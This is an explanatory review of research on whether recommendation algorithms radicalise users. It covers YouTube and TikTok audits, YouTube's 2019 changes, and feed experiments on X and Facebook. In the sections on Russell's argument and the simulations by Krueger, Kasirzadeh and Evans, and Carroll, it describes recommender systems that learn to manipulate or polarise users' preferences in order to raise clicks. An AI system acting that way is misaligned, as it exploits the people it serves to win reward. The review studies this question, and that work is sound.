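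A second measure did show some escalation. Other researchers had compiled lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels, which included conspiracy theorists and white nationalists but also socialists and religious conservatives. The share of recommendations pointing to these channels rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, then declined. About 36 per cent of all accounts, and 32 per cent of centrist accounts, encountered at least one of these channels along the way. The true share of recommendations may have been higher, because the lists covered fewer of the channels that appeared late in the chain.

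Haroon and colleagues' accounts always played the next recommended video, while people ignore most recommendations. The accounts also weren't signed in. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues dealt with both problems by recruiting 1,639 Americans who used their own YouTube accounts in autumn 2020 (*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, 2026). Each person began with one of 24 assigned videos. Some then clicked on whatever interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

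Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people, but only when they could choose what to click. The difference vanished under the fixed rules, so it came mainly from the users' choices. In both groups, the video now playing strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations, and the two most recent videos mattered most. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole". The recommendations became narrower along the way, but on average they moved people of all parties towards moderately conservative videos rather than the extreme of their own side.

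Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an earlier analysis of 527 participants that looked for individuals who differed from the average. Each participant followed fixed rules for 20 steps. Fourteen people, or about 3 per cent, ended up with recommendations that were both narrow and more liberal or conservative than 95 per cent of all the recommendations in the study. The ladder example shows how a small group like this can appear without any general push upwards. Even 3 per cent would be a large number of people on a site as big as YouTube.

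### Who sees extreme channels

Another approach is to record what people do when nobody tells them what to click. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the videos 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and the recommendations YouTube showed them. Experts had classed some channels as extremist and others as "alternative", a milder group that roughly matches what other researchers call anti-woke.

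Chen and colleagues defined a rabbit hole through four conditions, each of which narrows the one before:

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
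| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The 3 per cent in the last row happens to match the Brookings figure, but it is the share of people who clicked on at least one such recommendation, while Brookings counted people whose recommendations had become narrow and extreme. Chen and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound. If recommendations had led someone to subscribe to an extremist channel in 2018, for example, that person's later visits wouldn't count.

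In the study, 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels, and people who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched these channels far more. Recommendations helped to keep people watching, since 41 per cent of those shown alongside an extremist video were for other extremist videos. Links on other sites led to about half of all views of extremist and alternative videos, but also to 41 per cent of views of ordinary videos.

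The same records can be used to estimate roughly how often people moved back to milder videos, which Tufekci left out. Chen and colleagues report that 3.8 per cent of visits to extremist videos came from alternative ones, while only 0.8 per cent of visits to alternative videos came from extremist ones. They take this as a sign that people rarely move back to milder material. But participants watched almost six times as many alternative videos as extremist ones, so the figures imply about 1.9 moves from alternative to extremist videos per 10,000 videos watched, and 2.4 in the other direction. Traffic between the two groups was therefore roughly balanced, as on the ladder without a tilt.

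TikTok relies more on recommendations, so it could behave differently. In September 2025 and January 2026, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 automated accounts there for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). They used a language model to check whether each video matched the account's assigned interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

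When accounts started on TikTok with only American political videos, the share of relevant videos in their feeds soon settled at 60 to 80 per cent. Accounts assigned to one political side mostly got videos from that side, with no drift over time. Accounts interested in both sides got mainly left-leaning videos, and slightly more of them as the days passed, the opposite of the pull to the right on YouTube. Pecher and colleagues suspect that events in the United States may explain part of this. They measured each video's topic and side but not how extreme it was, so their results can't show whether a feed of left-wing videos became more extreme.

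### Whether political recommendations become angrier

Audits of political slant can't show whether recommendations become angrier, because extreme content isn't always angry. Two audits that measured emotion found opposite results, mainly because their programs chose videos differently.

In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) opened 4,542 short YouTube videos in browsers with no history and scrolled through 50 recommendations from each, watching for up to 3, 15 or 60 seconds. This yielded 685,842 videos, including repeats. When the starting videos were about Taiwan's 2024 election or the territorial dispute in the South China Sea, the recommendations moved away from the topic almost at once, whatever the watch time, and entertainment soon dominated. In the recommendations that followed the South China Sea videos, anger was common at first,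 then fell as joy rose.

A language model labelled the emotions from titles and transcripts. In tests on other texts, its emotion labels were correct only about 67 per cent of the time, so small emotional changes mean little. The change of topic was large, however, and the model was better at recognising topics. Cakmak and colleagues measured the sequence of recommendations YouTube gives an unfamiliar viewer, since their program's choices never indicated a preference for politics over dancing.

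Habib and Nithyanand's program did make choices. They created 560 signed-in accounts and gave most of them an emotional preference. An account that liked anger read the transcripts of the recommended videos, picked the one with the most angry language, and repeated this for 100 steps. Control accounts picked at random. The table shows how much more of the preferred quality the recommendations contained for accounts that looked for it:

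| Starting videos | Anger | Positive sentiment | The letter H |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | +138% | +49% | +32% |
| Fitness | +271% | +41% | +27% |
| Gaming | +116% | +4% | +25% |
| Random | +90% | +46% | +20% |

The letter H serves as a meaningless preference for comparison. Most of its increases could be due to chance, but neighbouring videos resemble each other in many ways, so picking videos for almost any quality can bring more of it. Anger rose much more than the letter H did. However, the percentages compare frequencies that may be very low to begin with, and a count of angry words would include both a political attack and a gamer shouting at a monster.

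Most of this anger came from the video being watched rather than the account's history. When Habib and Nithyanand requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in, the results were 6 to 9 per cent angrier than the personalised ones. They also showed all the accounts an identical set of videos. For the news videos, accounts that had been choosing angry content got recommendations about 14 per cent angrier than the control accounts. For gaming and random videos, the difference was small enough to be chance. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that the most recent videos matter most. A history of choosing angry videos had some effect on recommendations in new settings, but most of that effect would disappear if a viewer switched from angry news to kitten videos.

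Real viewing histories don't show a steady climb either. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent political action. The 52 people whose willingness rose markedly had watched videos with 6.8 per cent more angry language than the 286 whose views had stayed about the same. Over the year, however, the anger in their videos fell, while it rose in the videos the stable group watched. The records don't separate recommendations from searches and subscriptions, and they don't establish whether the videos changed anyone's opinions.

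The prediction about politics is too simple for recent years. Recommendations keep a political viewer among similar videos, and a viewer who keeps choosing the angriest one gets angrier recommendations. A viewer who clicks mechanically is led to slightly more fringe channels at most, and on YouTube Shorts is soon watching entertainment. None of the automated accounts posted comments, so these audits didn't test whether hostile replies push recommendations further.

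### What YouTube changed in 2019

Tufekci wrote her essay in March 2018. In January 2019, YouTube (2019) announced that it would recommend less borderline content. By June, the time Americans spent watching such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) put the drop at 70 per cent by the autumn, after more than 30 changes.

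This last figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, and covers only recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. A person who had already subscribed to a conspiracy channel could keep receiving its videos without affecting the figure. Chen and colleagues note that nobody outside the company had checked these claims against records of what people watched. The company also said in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1 per cent of American viewing, a smaller share than meditation videos.

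If the changes worked as described, Tufekci could have been right about 2018 even though Brown and colleagues found no general climb in 2020. Chen and colleagues likewise note that some of the resentful people they tracked may have found extremist channels through recommendations years earlier, and may have become more resentful as a result.

Evidence from before the changes is mixed. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, by Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, covered 330,925 videos on 349 channels. Haroon and colleagues cite it as showing that many users moved from moderate channels to extreme ones, but recommendations may not have caused the move. A news report reposted by the AI Incident Database describes an analysis of far-right chat rooms, where members named YouTube more often than anything else as the cause of their conversion. They could, however, have found the videos through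 a friend's link rather than a recommendation.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used browsing records from 2016 to 2019 to try to separate YouTube's influence from its users' own tastes. According to *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, people who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to view similar material elsewhere on the web, which suggests that their own tastes played a large part. By 2024, Ribeiro was arguing that anyone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people usually watch (quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, Brown, 2024).

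*Algorithmic Extremism*, a December 2019 study of nearly 800 political channels, went further and rejected the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people. But it appeared after most of that year's changes, and nobody can now test the 2018 system. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* points out that even the current system has become harder to audit, because YouTube has closed the data access that many of these studies used.

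### Whether harmless subjects stay harmless

YouTube's January 2019 announcement also includes a harmless example. Viewers had complained of getting endless cookie videos after watching a single snickerdoodle recipe. As far as the complaint goes, the recommendations were repetitive but did not become more extreme. The company said it had responded by drawing recommendations from a wider range of topics.

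Food did well on TikTok too. Pecher and colleagues showed 32 accounts an equal number of cooking videos and videos on a divisive subject: American politics, climate change, vaccines or the flat earth. The feeds became almost entirely cooking, even after the researchers showed the accounts another batch of divisive videos. Politics stayed prominent only when an account had started with politics alone, and even then about a quarter of the videos were about cooking. This suggests that provocative content doesn't always beat harmless content when a viewer likes both. Cooking may have won because TikTok has so much of it or because the company holds back divisive subjects, but outsiders can't tell which.

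There is little direct evidence about animal videos. Cakmak and colleagues drew their general set of starting videos from fifteen categories, including pets and animals. Recommendations from that set stayed mostly joyful or neutral in tone and mostly entertaining. The researchers don't report the animal videos separately, so any change in the recommendations that followed them could be hidden by the results for other categories, such as music, sport and comedy.

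Habib and Nithyanand found that recommendations can become angrier even when an account starts with innocent videos. Accounts that began with fitness videos and always chose angry ones saw the largest relative increase in anger, 271 per cent. Viewers who like gentle videos have no reason to choose that way, but the system did recommend angrier videos to accounts that kept choosing them.

Animal videos can also escalate in ways these audits would miss. Someone can put a puppy in danger to film its rescue, then put one in worse danger in the next video to keep the audience. A program that sorts videos by topic would still label them as animal videos, and one that looks for emotional words might record joy, because the puppy survives. Tufekci's jogging example is a reason to look for this kind of escalation, but none of the audits measured it. The evidence supports the narrower prediction that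 someone who watches videos on a harmless subject will mostly be shown more videos on harmless subjects, but it can't establish that the animal videos themselves stay harmless.

### From animals to extreme politics

MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019) describes tests by BuzzFeed News and The Atlantic, before the 2019 changes, in which clips from popular news or entertainment programmes eventually led to conspiracy videos. The tests do not show how often ordinary viewers followed such paths.

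Later evidence suggests that they are rare. In Cakmak and colleagues' general set, politics of any kind made up about a tenth of the starting videos but almost none of the recommendations. That result comes from browsers with no history, so it is a fair test of the popular story, in which a new viewer who has watched one animal video should get more animals.

Chen and colleagues studied people with long viewing histories. While participants watched mainstream news or ordinary channels, which made up 96.4 per cent of their viewing, YouTube very rarely recommended alternative or extremist videos, and participants almost never clicked on the few it did. About a tenth of visits to extremist videos came straight from a video on an ordinary channel, but many of those viewers already subscribed to extremist channels. One in 50,000 visits met all four rabbit-hole conditions and ended at an extremist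 video.

The ordinary channels covered music, games and other subjects besides animals, and the extension worked only in desktop browsers. Even so, this prediction has better support than the other two, at least since 2019. At that average rate, someone who watches 20 videos a day would follow such a recommendation to an extremist channel about once in seven years. A billion video visits at the same rate would include about 20,000 of these events. The risk isn't spread evenly.

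## Whether the system learns to change its users

Researchers programmed fixed tastes into the automated accounts used in the YouTube and TikTok audits. People's tastes can change, and what a feed shows them may help to change them. Stuart Russell claims that recommendation systems already exploit this. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage reproduced by Philosophies of Life, he argues that a system built to maximise clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they like. He thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and finds it hard to imagine a kind of article that die-hard centrists would reliably click on.

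Russell's argument goes further than Tufekci's. She says the system finds out what works on people as they are, while he says it changes them so that more things work on them. His claim requires three things to be true. Changed users must bring in more clicks, so that the system has an incentive to change them. A learning system must be able to discover this, and the systems that platforms actually use must have done so. Showing that the incentive exists doesn't establish that any system has discovered it.

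A system that maximises clicks benefits from a user's predictability only when it can match items to what that person wants. A person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. Suppose one reader wants politics on half of all days and sport on the others, and the system has no way to detect which they want on a given day. Half of its picks will fail, whereas a reader who always wants politics will click every time it shows them politics.

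### When provoking a user pays

A short-sighted system maximises the expected response to the next item, while a far-sighted one maximises the expected total over many items. Suppose the system has two items to show a moderate user, who clicks on neutral items with probability 0.5 and provocative ones with probability 0.4. Seeing one provocative item turns this user into a partisan, who clicks on provocative items with probability 0.8.

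The short-sighted system picks a neutral item because its chance of a click is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for a provocative item. The user stays moderate, so the system picks another neutral item, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks. The far-sighted system shows two provocative items, for an expected total of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. It loses 0.1 expected clicks on the first item and gains 0.3 on the second. If it discounts the second click by a factor γ, showing provocative items is better when 0.4 + 0.8γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which means γ is above one third.

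The result depends on how easily people change. If the provocative item changes only those who click on it, the far-sighted system gets an expected 0.4 clicks from the first item. The second item adds 0.4 × 0.8 from the new partisans and 0.6 × 0.5 from the others, who are now shown something neutral. The total is 1.02, barely more than the system would get by never provoking anyone. The advantage would grow with more items.

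Small changes to the assumptions also remove the difference between the two systems:

| Moderate's click rate on provocative items | Effect of seeing one | Short-sighted system shows | Far-sighted system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | User becomes a partisan | Two neutral items (1.0 clicks) | Two provocative items (1.2 clicks) |
| 0.6 | User becomes a partisan | Two provocative items (1.4 clicks) | Two provocative items (1.4 clicks) |
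| 0.4 | None | Two neutral items (1.0 clicks) | Two neutral items (1.0 clicks) |

In the second row, both systems turn a moderate into a partisan, but the short-sighted one does so only because provocation already gets more clicks. An observer who saw the change couldn't tell which system caused it.

A short-sighted system can even create partisans by accident in the first row. If it picks at random 10 per cent of the time, as the two-label program did, 5 per cent of its items will be provocative. After 20 items, about 64 per cent of moderates will have seen at least one provocative item and become partisans. From then on the system will show them provocation, because they now click on it.

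Learning that provocation increases clicks later is harder than learning what people click on now. Suppose a provocative item gets 0.1 fewer clicks on average than an ordinary one, but then raises the user's click rate from 50 to 50.1 per cent for the next 200 items. That adds 0.2 clicks, for a net gain of 0.1. By the two-standard-error rule, detecting the immediate loss would take about 200 showings of each kind of item, while detecting the net gain would take about 40,000 users in each group, followed for 200 items each. A large platform has enough users, but any of those 200 items might also have changed them, so the system has to work out which ones did.

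### Systems that changed simulated users

Several research groups have built small simulated environments that reward a system for changing its users, to see which systems learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can alter the data they will later receive. They call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and they wanted to know what makes learners start acting on it.

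One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set γ, the weight on future rounds, to 0, so the learner should always defect, and simple learners almost always did.

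Krueger and his co-authors then added a second layer of training, which ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now cooperated, although the reward was the same and each was still built to consider only the current round. Those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the second layer copied them.

They also found that setting γ to 0 did not always make a learner act short-sightedly, even without the outer layer. A learner using Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each possible choice, kept cooperating in three of five runs. It rarely switched moves, so the points earned by one cooperative move usually arrived as it made another.

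Companies also add an outer layer when they test rankers against each other. A platform that gives two versions of its ranker to two groups of users for a month, then keeps the one with more engagement, selects for anything that raises engagement by the end of the month, including changes in the users. The constant small experiments that Haugen described at Facebook could work like this even if every ranker in them were short-sighted, provided that each version kept the same users long enough to benefit from changing them. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news site.

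On that site, showing a topic always made users more interested in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer layer, the recommender was more accurate and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, usually until only one type was left. A system can therefore make its audience more predictable by driving other users away, without changing anyone's mind. Since users in this simulation were bound to change under any recommender, the simulation shows only that the outer layer can speed up the change. Among recommenders with less than 60 per cent accuracy, the outer layer was associated with smaller changes.

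*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation that is closer to Russell's story. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A moderate left-wing user starts with a 0.3 probability of clicking on a left-wing item, 0.25 for a centrist one and 0.1 for a right-wing one. Seeing items from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

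A far-sighted recommender trained with Q-learning learned a strategy with distinct phases. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed left-wing and centrist items, which revealed the user's type. For the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing items, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user what they liked, because the rule gave it no way to polarise them. It used the same strategy with users who were not in its training.

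The system has an incentive to provoke users because changing them can increase clicks. A moderate left-wing user who never changed would click on about 9 of 30 left-wing items. If provocation raised that user to the maximum by the halfway point, the last 15 items alone would get about 11 clicks.

Even so, a much cruder program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten items, then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one was almost as good. The similar rewards also suggest that manipulation added little in this small simulation. The cruder program wasn't entirely free of manipulation either, since about a third of its random picks came from the side the user opposed.

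Kasirzadeh and Evans also give the clearest definition of what Russell alleges. Manipulation is *learnable*, in their terms, if changing the user would raise the system's reward. A system *exploits* it if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. In the two-step example, the far-sighted system in the first row exploits manipulation, because it would show neutral items in the third row, where users don't change. Neither system in the second row exploits it.

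Russell co-authored a third simulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented users' preferences as directions on a circle. Users started out close together, but people chose less randomly at two other places on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone who moved there. The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

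| How the chosen items scored | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, from people who were now choosing things they would earlier have placed no value on. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, but less. The last column shows a far-sighted recommender whose objective also rewarded items that scored well on the other two measures. It did far better on both, and its engagement was only 8 per cent below the short-sighted recommender's.

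Carroll and colleagues also propose a way to check a recommender before releasing it. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories to infer what users wanted at each moment, then used it to forecast how a new recommender would change them. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order, though its estimates of their scores were sometimes far off. A platform could try this with its own logs, but it couldn't check the forecasts against real users' true preferences, because nobody can observe those directly.

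In all three simulations, users change in ways the researchers chose. Carroll and colleagues say they picked a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. Real users might also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which people who know that content influences them can limit the drift in their opinions by consuming less of it, and still get some benefit from the platform.

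### Asking for evidence

In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff raised Russell's claim on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on the risks of AI, in a post titled *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021). He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users, but doubted that any system was doing so yet. Because people are hard to change, he expected any gain from making them more predictable to be lost in noise and outweighed by the gains from showing them what they already like. He also distinguished new preferences from new information. Someone who discovers a channel through YouTube and goes on to watch fifty of its videos may have wanted such videos all along.

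The best reply, from a user called reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and some of them become more extreme as a result. This is the second row of the two-step table. He asked whether training would still produce the same system if extreme content did not make people more predictable. He guessed that it would, because such content gets clicks straight away. His question uses essentially the same counterfactual as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition.

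Others defended Russell. A user called nora argued that if preferences are malleable enough, and the systems powerful enough to detect it, the pressure towards manipulation is strong. She thought both conditions were probably met. SamClarke questioned whether it matters if a system radicalises people "intentionally", since Russell's argument only requires that changing people be a good way to score well in training. But reallyeli's question was whether training favoured extreme content because it gets immediate clicks or because it changes users, and that doesn't depend on intentions.

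Nobody in the thread produced a measurement showing that a deployed system had learned to change its users. The closest anyone came was Flodorner, who linked to a paper showing that Facebook had experimented with far-sighted reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. Six months later Vendrov and Nixon, who had listed political radicalisation among the side effects of recommendation systems, added a note to their post conceding that the evidence for harms directly attributable to such systems was "quite weak and speculative".

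A later study tried to measure something similar on Amazon. According to its conclusion, republished by HackerNoon, the researchers analysed more than 50,000 customers and found that changing their preferences on the site had become harder over time. They warned that their method selects an unusual sample of customers. The increased difficulty could also mean that the recommender had become better at predicting from old purchases, without any strategy for keeping people's preferences the same.

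### How far ahead deployed systems look

Russell describes a typical system as one that maximises click-through, the probability of a click on the item shown. Taken literally, that objective covers only the current item, so the ranker has no reason to give up a click now for more clicks later. His argument holds only if the system has a long-term objective or an outer layer like the one in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

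At least one very large platform has a far-sighted objective. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a reinforcement learning system that Google launched on YouTube, first on the page where people watch videos and then on the home page and Shorts. For each candidate, it estimates how much satisfaction the viewer will accumulate after clicking, compared with leaving the page without clicking on anything. It multiplies this difference by the probability that the viewer, on reaching the video in the list, clicks on it as opposed to leaving:

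score = [chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving)] × extra future satisfaction

So a video gets credit for what people watch afterwards. With invented numbers, a neutral video with a first factor of 0.5 and extra satisfaction of 2 scores 1.0, while a provocative video with 0.4 and 3 scores 1.2 and ranks first. The second video would get the same credit if it were the opening episode of a good series, because the formula counts later viewing whatever the reason for it.

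Several details make Russell's story less likely on YouTube. The reward measures user satisfaction, not clicks. The system trains on viewing from the past few days, so if changing someone's politics took months to raise the reward, the training data would show little of that effect. The part that learns the long-term values has only about 10,000 parameters, though it also uses the video's topic and predictions from much larger models.

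The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent over the previous system, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.38, and a later improvement added 0.66 per cent. Wu and colleagues measured these gains over about a week, which is too short to show much of the benefit from slowly changing users. The new system also differed from the old one in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from looking ahead.

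Elsewhere, far-sighted training is less common or covers a shorter period. Wu and colleagues say that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou use formulas like X's weighted sum to combine short-term predictions. But such platforms often search automatically for the weights that do best on the company's metrics. That search is an outer layer, and if the metric covers weeks of use, it could favour weights that change users.

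Pinterest wants people to come back, but *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that no known reinforcement learning system explicitly targeted long-term revisits at Pinterest's scale. Pinterest instead ranks items partly by the predicted chance that someone will save and revisit them. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that raised engagement within a session on a video streaming platform. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports more than a month of tests on a large short-video platform, but in its offline evaluation "long term" also means a single session.

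In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (July 2026), Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues at the Russian company VK write that the models that select candidates usually learn from short-sighted objectives. They add that even some systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, learn to agree with an existing ranker instead of maximising long-term reward. Their own music recommender uses a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, so a response ten songs later counts about a third as much as one now. That is enough to avoid boring someone with five similar songs in a row, but it gives little weight to what the person will like next year.

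Another obstacle is that these systems mostly learn from logs of what an older system showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items in which the older system had mostly shown the least rewarding ones. A learner that used the log without correction settled on mediocre items. With a correction for how often the older system had shown each item, the learner found the best one. A manipulative sequence that an older system almost never produced would be similarly hard to discover, though the correction shows that rarity alone doesn't rule it out.

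Simulations therefore support the first two parts of Russell's claim, and the public record shows that some deployed systems look ahead. It doesn't show that any of them has learned to make people more extreme. The record is incomplete, because companies choose what to publish and can report engagement gains without mentioning changes in users' politics.

### Whether feeds change opinions

The incentive exists only if people respond to what they see by changing. Randomised experiments have tested this on real people, with mixed results.

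The largest test of YouTube-style recommendations found very little change. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a video site that looked like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations. Across three experiments, 7,851 people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then picked up to four more, each time from four recommendations. The recommendations came mainly from the same side as the video just watched for some people, and equally from both sides for others.

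The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their opinions about policy. This is evidence against the idea that a few one-sided videos push the average person to an extreme, especially since the researchers had made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. However, people watched in a single session, and the researchers looked for changes over about a week. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. Russell's argument is about years of use, during which a system could gain from shifts too small for such an experiment to detect.

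Feelings towards political opponents seem easier to change. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. These posts made up about a tenth of people's feeds. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved such posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

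People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming), but the two results point in opposite directions, as they should if the posts caused them. Most people said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. The posts also changed people's anger and sadness while they were scrolling, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but this had faded by the survey after the experiment.

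By Russell's argument, a system has an incentive to make people hostile only if hostile people click more. Piccardi and colleagues, whose study later appeared in *Science*, found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked, reposted or replied. People who saw more hostile posts did like and repost at higher rates, but differences of that size could be due to chance. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. One week may be too short for changed feelings to affect habits, but so far the evidence that hostility increases engagement is much weaker than the evidence that the feed changes people's feelings.

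In a much longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. One ranker moved up posts that showed curiosity, compassion or careful reasoning, and a second also moved insults and outrage down. A third added posts that contradicted political stereotypes. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would appeal to both parties, and a fifth added reliable news.

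Together, the five rankers reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD. On a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own less warmly. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average increase of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The ranker that also moved outrage down and the one that added news had the largest effects, 0.042 and 0.044 SD. Support for political violence, empathy for opponents and knowledge of the news did not change measurably.

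The alternative rankers reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's own ranker had learned to polarise people because this kept them on the site, replacing its choices with less polarising ones should have reduced the time they spent there, but four of the five rankers appeared to increase it. X's ranker was evidently not keeping these people on the site as long as it could have, whatever it had done to their politics. The drop in use on Facebook fits Russell's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people had enjoyed some of the posts the new rankers removed.

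The changes made users' reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankers that added news and stereotype-breaking posts. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the same rankers might have larger effects if a platform adopted them everywhere. Creators might then also change what they post, which no browser extension can test.

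### What stays when the ranker is gone

Most of the experiments that found no effect on opinions removed or reduced something in users' feeds. Studies with Meta in 2020 gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, and none of these changes affected political attitudes. But the people in these studies had already spent years with a ranked feed. If the feed had changed them early on, a few months without it might not change them back.

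Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a seven-week experiment on X. About a quarter of their 4,965 participants had already chosen the chronological feed. When some of these people switched to the ranked feed, their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined index (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. They also became more hostile to Ukraine's president. They did not change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one.

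People who switched the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, showed no change in any of these views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to accounts that people start following while using the ranked feed and keep following after they turn it off. Among participants who started with the chronological feed, 12 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed.

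This is the best evidence that a ranker in normal use changes people's political views. But the direction of the change doesn't fit Russell's mechanism particularly well. A system that made people predictable by making them extreme should push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did. Hostility between the parties should also grow. On X, the average user moved in one direction and hostility stayed the same. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, and people seem to have absorbed some of what they read.

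### Why changed opinions don't prove that the system learned to change them

The code Twitter published in 2023 scores each post only by the immediate responses to it, so nothing in the known design would have rewarded X's ranker for changing its users. If the code in use during the experiment was similar, the ranker changed people's opinions as a by-product of ranking for immediate responses, unless the company's tuning had selected for that effect.

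People's behaviour can also change when their tastes haven't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial content. People engaged with it, the recommender learned from their responses, and their feeds and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute much of this to the recommender adapting to people, rather than to the campaign persuading them. If someone watches more political videos this year than last, their tastes may have changed, or the recommender may only now have detected tastes they already had.

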